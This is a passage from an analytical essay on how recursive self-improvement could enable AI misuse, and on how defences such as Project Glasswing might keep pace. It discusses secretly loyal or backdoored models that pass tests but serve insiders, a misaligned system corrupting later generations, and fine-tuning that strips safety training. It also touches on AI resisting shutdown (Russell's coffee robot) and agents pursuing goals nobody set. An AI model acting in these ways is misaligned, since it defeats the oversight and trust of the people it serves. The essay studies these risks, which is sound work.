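A thief would have to copy the weights, remove the safeguards, run the model on other computers, have it do enough research to produce a stronger successor, and then use the successor for an attack. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that they knew of no confirmed, public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. They also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A spy agency that had stolen weights would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of public cases is only mildly reassuring.

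Stolen weights may be worth less than people assume. Banerjee's informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that the weights reveal a model's architecture but not much about how its developer trained it. The thief also couldn't make money by selling access, because the victim could offer the same service more cheaply. If free open-weight models are only a few months behind, most stolen models would soon lose their value.

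Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research. If OpenAI had a model that made its research five times as fast, a country that stole it could speed up its own AI programme in the same way and might overtake the leaders. Google's reasoning is similar, except that Google expects part of the speed-up to depend on the victim's tools, which the thief would not have. Banerjee thinks anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too.

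A lack of computing power is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose the owner needs six months to produce the next generation, and research speed depends on the number of AI researchers raised to the power of 0.6, the value of λ used earlier to illustrate the growth model. The number of AI researchers is proportional to the number of computers running them. A state with a tenth of the owner's computers would then need about two years to produce the same generation, and a criminal group with a thousandth would need about 32 years. The criminal group would take even longer in practice, because this estimate ignores the computing power needed for large experiments and the final training run.

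Lack of skill is no longer much of an obstacle to building a language model, at least a small one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), working as an ordinary user, asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could. From that one general instruction, the system built a small model from scratch. When asked to improve the model, it tried a range of changes, with some success. The result was still far weaker than the AI that had built it. Conitzer attributes the gap to scale and finds it somewhat reassuring when it comes to ordinary users.

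The barrier is also falling. Another RAND report found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 in three years. The criminals would still be as far behind the leaders as before, but an attack only requires a model good enough to carry it out. Self-improvement could lower the barrier faster if the better methods leaked, and RAND counts such know-how among the most valuable assets in AI.

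Someone who can't steal a strong model may still be able to distill it as a customer, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US agencies say six AI companies based in China did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Townsend (2026) adds in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that distillation can reveal how a model reasons.

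The six companies make AI models and are accused of copying abilities, not of planning attacks. But if the agencies are right, a model's abilities can be copied even when its weights are secure. The copy's owner could also start any later self-improvement from a stronger model, though they would still need the computers.

So this route is mainly open to states and perhaps large companies. For now, a terrorist cell seems unlikely to be able to improve a stolen model itself. It would do better to wait for somebody else's improvements to reach it.

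### Progress that outruns rules and safeguards

If companies improved their AI models and released them without adequate protection, malicious users wouldn't have to improve anything themselves. A developer has to test each new model and build safeguards for it. Suppose that takes three months. The developer has plenty of time if a new generation arrives once a year, but if one arrives every two months, the next model is ready before the safeguards for the last one are. The company must then hold the new model back or release it with protections designed for a weaker one.

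*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how AI companies use their own models, gives an example of how such a squeeze could begin. In the example, a company's algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. AI raises this to nine times, so the company makes two normal years' progress in one. According to the report, a company would also want each new model to take over the research as soon as possible, which would leave little time to check it.

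In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord argues that self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. AI capabilities would advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation within the company developing the AI, and society's ability to understand what is happening. That safeguards would lag seems more certain for some than for others. AI could plausibly help engineers build a filter for dangerous requests much faster, because they can test whether the filter works. It is harder to see how AI would speed up agreement in a parliament as much.

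Ord also expects larger jumps in ability from one release to the next. With gradual progress, criminals might use a model to break into small firms a year or two before anyone could use one against a national power grid, so the grid's operators would have some warning. A large jump could bring both abilities at once.

Outsiders may not know how advanced a company's AI is, because they can test only the models it releases. It is unclear whether the law covers unreleased models. The European Union's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* argues that this wording could reasonably include models used only inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also finds provisions that seem to apply to internal use. It mentions one leading company's plan to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated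 researcher by March 2028. The eighteen months between those dates would leave little time to clarify the law, let alone write a new one.

This route requires the least from the attacker, but it is also the easiest for the developer to block. A model that stays on its developer's servers gives no direct help to outside criminals, so a company whose safeguards lag behind its model's capabilities can wait to release it. Competition makes waiting harder, however, and the longer a company keeps a very capable model to itself, the more it matters whether someone steals it or whether the company's own staff can be trusted.

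### A lead that keeps widening

Self-improvement could also turn a modest lead into a very large one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, more computing power and better algorithms together bring a ninefold gain, so a rival following the same path six months later is behind by a factor of 3. If both companies move twice as fast and the rival stays six months behind, the factor is 9. At four times the speed, it is 81. These factors measure inputs to AI rather than power over other people, but they show why Ord thinks self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

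The rival might also catch up by hiring the leader's staff, distilling the leader's models or stealing their weights. Leaks that help thieves therefore also make it harder for one company to dominate. To keep widening its lead, the leader would have to protect its secrets better than AI companies seem to now.

According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, outsiders might not notice a company's lead in AI. Governments can watch for new data centres and large purchases of chips, but a company that progressed mainly through better software would need neither. It might acquire intelligence analysis and cyberweapons equal to a major state's, without any of the democratic checks that a state faces. The company could also outcompete businesses that rely on human workers, and its AI workers would not strike or complain to a regulator.

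The lead becomes misuse only when somebody decides to use it to harm or dominate others. They would then have to turn better software into power over people and things, and how easy that would be depends on how far self-improvement goes. Conitzer distinguishes between a "supercharged" version of today's AI, which would hack systems and prove theorems much more easily, AI that runs factories and robots in the physical world, and AI that people could no longer understand at all.

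Supercharged software alone might let a leading state break into its rivals' networks almost whenever it wanted, but it wouldn't remove their nuclear weapons. Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself*, which Conitzer quotes, also predicts that ordinary bottlenecks will remain, since more intelligence doesn't make elections happen sooner or reveal a drug's effects decades in advance. Domination would be much more plausible if the leading state could also build robots and weapons quickly, but building them takes time, and other people can see at least some of it happening.

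One objection is that the leader may be a responsible developer. A careful company with a large lead could slow down, strengthen its safeguards and help others defend themselves without being overtaken, whereas a company with a rival close behind might feel that it couldn't. The objection has some merit, and it is a reason to care which developer is ahead.

But it requires a great deal of the leader. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that plausibly no human can be trusted with the power that comes from controlling a vastly superior AI system. If several people have access, any one of them might try to use the system against everyone else. A responsible chief executive can also be replaced, be overruled by a government or have the system stolen. Whoever first had the lead would need to set up something to restrain their successors, because their own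 good intentions would not last as long as the lead.

Fear of a less responsible rival may also start recursive self-improvement. Conitzer describes a common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody began recursive self-improvement, but each party does better by beginning it whatever the other does. Some people at a meeting Conitzer attended in October disputed this, and they seem right that it depends on what the parties fear. If a company thinks a disaster would be much worse than losing the race, and that its own entry would make a disaster more likely, it does better to stay out even when its rival goes ahead. But if it thinks the rival's victory would be just as bad as a disaster, it will probably join in.

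### Insiders who seize control

A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn someone. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently advanced AI would let a very small group do without most of these people, even in an established democracy.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which behave normally in tests but serve those leaders at critical moments. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use its abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were powerful enough to take over.

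*AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They may begin with no plan to seize anything and drift into using the model for personal ends. Such a project would once have needed staff and left written records, but with AI doing the work, few other people would have to know. Companies also keep "helpful-only" research models that comply with every request, so insiders may not have to get around refusals.

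*AI Integrity* (2026) puts sophisticated secret loyalties at the difficult end of its range of attacks. It also gives a simpler example of hidden tampering, a military drone that works normally in testing but fails to engage targets that carry an enemy's markings. A secretly loyal system would need much more than one trigger. It would have to recognise what would help its master in situations nobody had foreseen, and conceal its loyalty from anyone who examined it.

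A much cruder case has already come to light. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seems to have confirmed this. A loyalty trained into a model's weights would be far harder to find than that instruction, which was a line of text that someone could read and delete.

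Self-improvement makes this kind of plot easier. As AI systems take over training their successors, fewer people see how that training is done, and fewer can object. Ord points out that one misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one, and a secretly loyal system could do the same for the plotters, who might then have to tamper with only one generation. Rapid improvement would also give insiders a greater advantage over everyone else in the AI they can use, including over the government that is supposed to supervise them.

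*AI Integrity* warns that a sudden jump in capability, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, could also put executives under unprecedented temptation or pressure to plant secret loyalties in AI systems. Google currently considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insider misuse of the dangerous abilities it tracks. These controls may well be enough for a rogue employee, but they do much less to restrain the people who decide who gets access.

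The plot would still have to succeed outside the company. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which studies how civilian control of AI-dependent forces might fail, stresses that AI systems can contribute to a coup but can't carry one out merely by coordinating with one another. Research on past coups suggests that armed units comply partly because they expect the plotters to win. AI might help create that expectation, for instance by taking over communications, but human soldiers could still refuse. Their refusal matters less as armies hand more of their work to machines, particularly if all the machines come from one supplier.

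*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers it probably more plausible that people already in power would gradually consolidate it than that someone would stage a coup. They could use AI to watch opponents and do the work of officials who refuse to cooperate, and soldiers might never face a single day when they had to choose sides. Rulers have always both needed and feared their security forces, but a ruler who replaced those forces with AI would have the new problem of depending on the AI systems and the companies that provide them.

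### Could an attacker steer such a system?

If self-improvement produced a system that nobody could control, a terrorist or a scheming general couldn't control it either. On this view, the warnings about misuse and loss of control can't both be right about the same system, because people can misuse a system only if it obeys them, and if it doesn't, misuse is a minor concern.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. They agree with the objection that people can't carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't share their goals. A would-be dictator, for instance, needs a system that will still be obedient next year. But they argue that alignment comes in degrees, so a system might follow instructions well enough to complete one terrible task and still be too unreliable to run a dictatorship. If the system is very powerful, one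 task may be enough to do great harm.

They also distinguish a system whose goals happen to match its user's goals today from one that adapts as the user's goals change. The first kind may be enough for a single attack. Seizing and holding power requires the second kind, because it takes many steps and some of them can't be planned in advance. The objection therefore applies more strongly to coups and world domination than to a terrorist attack.

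Thieves who have the weights are in much the same position as the model's designers. They can use the same techniques, which work for good and bad goals alike, to make the model serve their own goals. In 2022, Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on feedback from another model, and acknowledged that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a small amount of further training can cheaply override the safety training of current models.

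Self-improvement also makes the attacker's task harder in one way, because the AI's goals could change with each new generation. Suppose each successor has a 90% chance of remaining obedient. The chance that the attacker is still in control is about 73% after three generations and about 35% after ten. The owner of the original model has the same problem, but probably has more safety researchers and better tests. An attacker in a hurry might also accept a much lower chance of staying in control.

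An attacker could also stop improving the model early. Someone who wants to shut down a country's hospitals needs only a model capable of doing that. If the third generation is capable enough and still obedient, the attacker has no reason to build the tenth. So the objection rules out some of the most extreme scenarios, in which a criminal commands a machine far beyond human understanding, but it leaves a wide range of systems that are both dangerous and controllable.

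If the attacker did lose control, the result could be worse than the misuse they had in mind. A thief who removed the safeguards, skipped the tests and rushed through several generations would have created exactly the conditions that people who worry about loss of control want to avoid.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think developers might avoid having to choose between the two dangers. They could build systems whose goals are limited in time and scope, or align a system with the interests of everyone it might affect, so that its operators could not use it to exploit anyone. This could help against an ordinary malicious user, but it would do less against designers or people who steal the system, since they can retrain it. It is also unclear how to align a system with the interests of eight billion people who disagree.

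### Would existing models be enough?

The last objection is that misuse could be catastrophic, but self-improvement has little to do with it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. If an existing model without safeguards could help someone start a pandemic, the world would be in grave danger even if AI research stopped tomorrow.

The strength of this objection depends on the harm. With its safeguards off, a model like GPT-6.2 Astra may well be able to help cause more than a billion dollars in damage, which would meet California's definition of a catastrophe. There is much less evidence that such a model could help kill hundreds of millions of people. The best laboratory trial found that 2025 models gave novices little help, and Anthropic's uncertainty about its newer models is not evidence that they could help a biologist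 through every step of causing a pandemic.

Even if existing models were enough for some attacks, better ones could make attacks more likely to succeed or more severe. An attack with a 90% chance of success can become only slightly more likely to succeed, but one with a 1% chance could become up to 100 times as likely. The severity of an attack could also increase, without such a nearby limit. For example, a model that could design a much worse disease would be more dangerous than one that helps someone spread a known disease, even if the attacker was no more likely to succeed.

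The objection also doesn't apply to dangers that existing models don't pose. Nobody could replace an army with them, and no company's lead is large enough for it to dominate the world. Those dangers depend on much more capable AI, which self-improvement could bring sooner and perhaps to fewer people. For terrorism and cyberattacks, however, the objection is partly right. Slowing self-improvement wouldn't remove whatever danger comes from models that people can already use, and protecting against those models would be worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

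## Could defences keep pace?

Better AI may not make misuse worse, because defenders could gain as much from it as attackers do. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software for a criminal can also find them for the company that wrote the software, which may get the model months earlier. In 2026 defenders often found software flaws first, but they were much slower at fixing them.

### The offence-defence balance

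The offence-defence balance is the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks", a definition that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) takes from international relations. Other writers use the term for how much each side must invest to win, or for how much damage attacks do. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several such meanings and concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for a government, but judging whether better AI raises the danger still requires asking whether AI shifts the balance towards offence or defence.

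In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found that when attackers and defenders in computer security both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers while both sides invest little, and defenders once both invest a lot. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this finding to AI. Better AI resembles extra investment because it gives each side more skilled work for the same money.

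Here is an invented example of how the advantage could change sides. A program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search separately, and each side has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw. Defenders fix a share, f, of the flaws they find before anyone can use them. On average, the number of flaws that attackers have found and can still use is:

usable flaws = 100 × p × (1 − f × p)

| Chance of finding each flaw | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix one in eight |
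|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 87.5 |

When attackers and defenders both search badly for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better searching by both gives attackers more flaws that defenders have missed. Once both search well, defenders find nearly all the flaws too, but this helps only if they also repair them. If defenders fix half or less of what they find, better searching by both sides never reduces the number of flaws that attackers can use.

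The pattern doesn't hold for every technology. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military technologies, and some, such as missiles, probably favour attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the pattern also doesn't help a defender who invests nothing.

### Why biology is harder to defend than software

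A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to every customer at almost no cost. The legal scholar Peter Swire therefore argued that publicising flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, helps defenders more than hackers. Such flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and publicity prompts programmers to fix them.

AI weakens that argument somewhat, because attackers can use a published fix to find the original flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. If a fix is public for a week before users receive it, attackers may now be able to exploit the flaw during that week.

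A vaccine can't be sent to everyone at once like a software update. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later, but US regulators didn't authorise it until 18 December. If AI had cut the design work to two minutes, people would have waited almost as long. Every dose also has to be manufactured and given to someone, while a virus copies itself.

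Defenders may not be able to keep up even with a better model than the attacker's. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

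Slow physical work also delays attackers, who have to obtain materials and succeed in the laboratory. The trials found that AI helped novices much less there than on written tasks. But an attacker with a contagious agent might need to succeed only once, while defenders would have to protect whole countries.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of AI for defence so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's update *Project Glasswing* (2026).

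Fixing the flaws went much more slowly than finding them. The maintainers of open-source projects, many of whom are volunteers, had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes in its count, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

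By 2 November the backlog was much larger. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had told maintainers about 5,087, and they had fixed 629, or about one in eight. This is the share in the last column of the invented example. Many of the reports were probably too new to judge, however.

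Critics doubt the figures. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, found only 217 fixes among the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had listed publicly. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws. A false report also takes up a volunteer's time, so a tool that finds flaws quickly but leaves the checking to others can slow down repairs.

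VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The figure does suggest that most flaws never matter much, so a count of unfixed ones overstates the risk. But it is weak evidence of what attackers could do if they had a model like Mythos Preview, because they would look for the flaws most useful to them.

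Organisations that fix their own code did far better than the volunteers. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in a single release while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The shortage is therefore partly one of paid staff, which money could ease. Anthropic has since widened access to its security models, but Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still see repair as the bottleneck.

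Many attackers don't need new flaws. The UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none of the weaknesses involved are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This reflects poorly on how organisations maintain their systems, but it also means that familiar precautions would stop many of these attacks. *Cyber chief*, the NCSC's November warning about attacks on critical infrastructure, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

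### The cryptography findings

Some weaknesses take years to repair. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets computers check who sent them. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. On 3 December Martin (2026) had reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, that the NCSC's chief technology officer had confirmed the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in use.

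The remedy is to replace the affected algorithms with post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies' findings do not affect the US standards for these methods. But replacing cryptography means changing a great many programs and devices. The US National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

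Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they previously intended. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, depending on the type of cryptography, and until 2035 to finish. If an attacker found the same weaknesses in two years, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably be safe, but an agency that waited for its 2030 deadline could be exposed for more than a year.

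The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can. Even a complete switch to new cryptography would not protect a message that someone recorded in 2026, whereas a fix for an ordinary software flaw works as soon as a user installs it.

Keeping a weakness secret gives defenders time only until somebody else finds it. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. The companies still seem right to have withheld the details, because attackers could have started work on them at once and ordinary users would have gained little.

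The replacement methods may eventually fail too. On 30 November Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind some of the new standards. The attack has no practical consequences today, but Anthropic wrote that it lowers long-term confidence in those methods. The NSA has left the standards unchanged. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that readiness now depends on being able to swap algorithms quickly, rather than on trust in any single one.

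### How much time defenders have

Adaptation time is the period between a dangerous ability first appearing in a frontier model and becoming widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer" because in that period society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

Toner was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes keeping dangerous AI out of terrorists' hands by tracking chips and guarding model weights. But the computing power needed to match any fixed level of ability falls every year, so a government that tried to block a dangerous level permanently would have to watch a growing number of people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner thinks the attempt would fail and would threaten people's freedom. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues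 make a similar case for adaptation and add that restrictions also block beneficial uses.

How long open-weight models trail the best closed ones gives a rough estimate of adaptation time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index of general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

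The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier estimated 4 to 7 months, a narrower gap than in AISI's 2025 tests. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because some developers tune their models to public tests.

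These figures count from a closed model's public release, but its developer knows what it can do before then. Defenders can use the extra time only if the developer tells them, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. The figures could also overstate how long criminals have to wait, since some already use closed models through illegal resellers, and someone might steal the weights.

Once an open-weight model catches up with the leading models, its developer's safeguards offer little protection. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

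Defenders are safe if they finish within the adaptation time. Otherwise they are exposed for the difference:

exposure = time needed for the defence − adaptation time

Suppose open-weight models catch up in 6 months and a defence takes 9 months: 3 to design it and 6 to test, manufacture and install it.

| What changes | Adaptation time | Time for the defence | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
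| Open-weight models catch up twice as fast | 3 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| They catch up twice as fast, and so do defenders | 3 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| They catch up twice as fast, and design becomes instant | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |

Faster progress is not in itself bad for defenders, because if everything happens twice as fast, the exposure lasts half as long. The danger comes from speeding up only one side. In the last row, AI does all the design work instantly, and society is still no better off than at the start.

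How often new dangers appear matters too. If one appears each year and leaves people exposed for 3 months, they are exposed a quarter of the time. If recursive self-improvement brought a new one every 3 months, people would always be exposed to something, and the same officials and engineers would have to deal with all of these dangers.

### Speeding up defence first

Some researchers conclude that society should specifically speed up protective work. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that people have some choice about which uses of AI arrive first. General progress will probably produce most useful tools eventually, but developers can get a particular tool sooner by gathering the right data, building software around existing models or giving it more computing power. Even a small speed-up could matter a great deal if it meant a protective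 tool arrived before the danger. In the example above, starting 3 months earlier would eliminate the original exposure.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls a similar idea "defensive acceleration", or d/acc. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed favouring technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. He particularly likes defences that don't require a central authority to decide who is dangerous. An air filter, for example, removes a virus regardless of who released it, without anyone having to monitor private messages.

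Bengio and colleagues warn that developing AI for defence may also speed up attacks, since a program that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Defensive acceleration therefore works best for measures that attackers can't use themselves, such as installing fixes faster, stockpiling masks or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The most serious objection is that AI doesn't speed up the slowest parts of defence, such as clinical trials, factory construction and agreement in parliament. Glasswing suggests that this is a problem even in software, where Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. If the slow steps can't get faster, better AI will mostly help defenders design things that they then have to wait for.

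The objection is partly right, but some of these delays are a matter of priorities. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their cryptographic switch forward by years once they had a reason to. Defenders can also take many slow steps before they know exactly what the danger will be. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, better monitoring for disease, and factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine. None of these has to wait for better AI, though someone has to pay for them before an emergency.

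Toner would also lengthen the adaptation time where possible by delaying open releases of the most capable models and forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Even so, Toner is not optimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered a more drastic way to gain time, suggesting that governments might need the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Such a cut would give factories and parliaments time to catch up, but only if the countries with the most chips agreed to it.

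## What experts say about the catastrophic risk

Most of the famous warnings about advanced AI are about losing control of it. Fewer are about misuse, and some of the most widely signed statements don't specify which danger the signatories fear. The number of eminent people who sign open letters is therefore poor evidence that misuse could be catastrophic.

### Warnings about losing control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take one of the most extreme positions of any well-known writers. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) is about superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They write that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They argue that developers can't choose exactly which goals a trained system ends up with. They expect that a superintelligence with goals its developers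 didn't intend would take the resources people need to live, and that nobody could stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it hardly matters whether a terrorist or a well-meaning company builds a superintelligence, because neither would control it. On this view, there is almost no way to misuse a superintelligence, although people could still misuse weaker systems. The Hugging Face break-in somewhat supports their claim about goals, because the agents pursued something OpenAI had not asked for. It is much weaker evidence that extinction is nearly certain, because people were able to shut the agents down.

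Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has warned about both the misuse of AI and the loss of control over it. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors from using it for bad things". In December 2024 he told BBC radio that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction within 30 years, and added that "we've never had to deal with things more intelligent than ourselves before".

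Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a simple version of the argument about control in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction. This would help less against misuse, since a malicious developer could leave the uncertainty out. Russell has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which are a misuse risk.

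Warnings from inside the companies multiplied in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* Coxon's complaint that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Within days, several better-known researchers publicly agreed.

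One was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment research and joined its board and safety committee that week. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and says "most people could die" as a result. Yudkowsky and Soares go further, doubting that anyone could make the alignment robust enough in time and expecting everyone to die.

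OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In October, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving estimated in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because people develop AI smarter than they are.

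China's official press has begun to use similar language. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence that the fear isn't confined to American companies and their critics, though it doesn't commit the Chinese government to slowing AI development.

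### Warnings about both dangers

The best-known joint statement is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, agreed that the world should make it "a global priority" to keep AI from causing human extinction, as it should with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't specify how extinction would happen, which probably made it easier for so many people to agree on it. In a longer paper that year, the center's researchers covered malicious use as well as rogue AI, but signing the sentence didn't commit anyone to their list of risks.

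In July 2023 Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Australia's ABC that the chance of a catastrophic outcome was about 20%. He combined the chance that AI would reach human level within a decade with the chance that either AI systems or people would then turn the technology against humanity. His estimate would therefore include an attack by a terrorist, whereas Hinton's reasoning was mainly about machines that people can't control.

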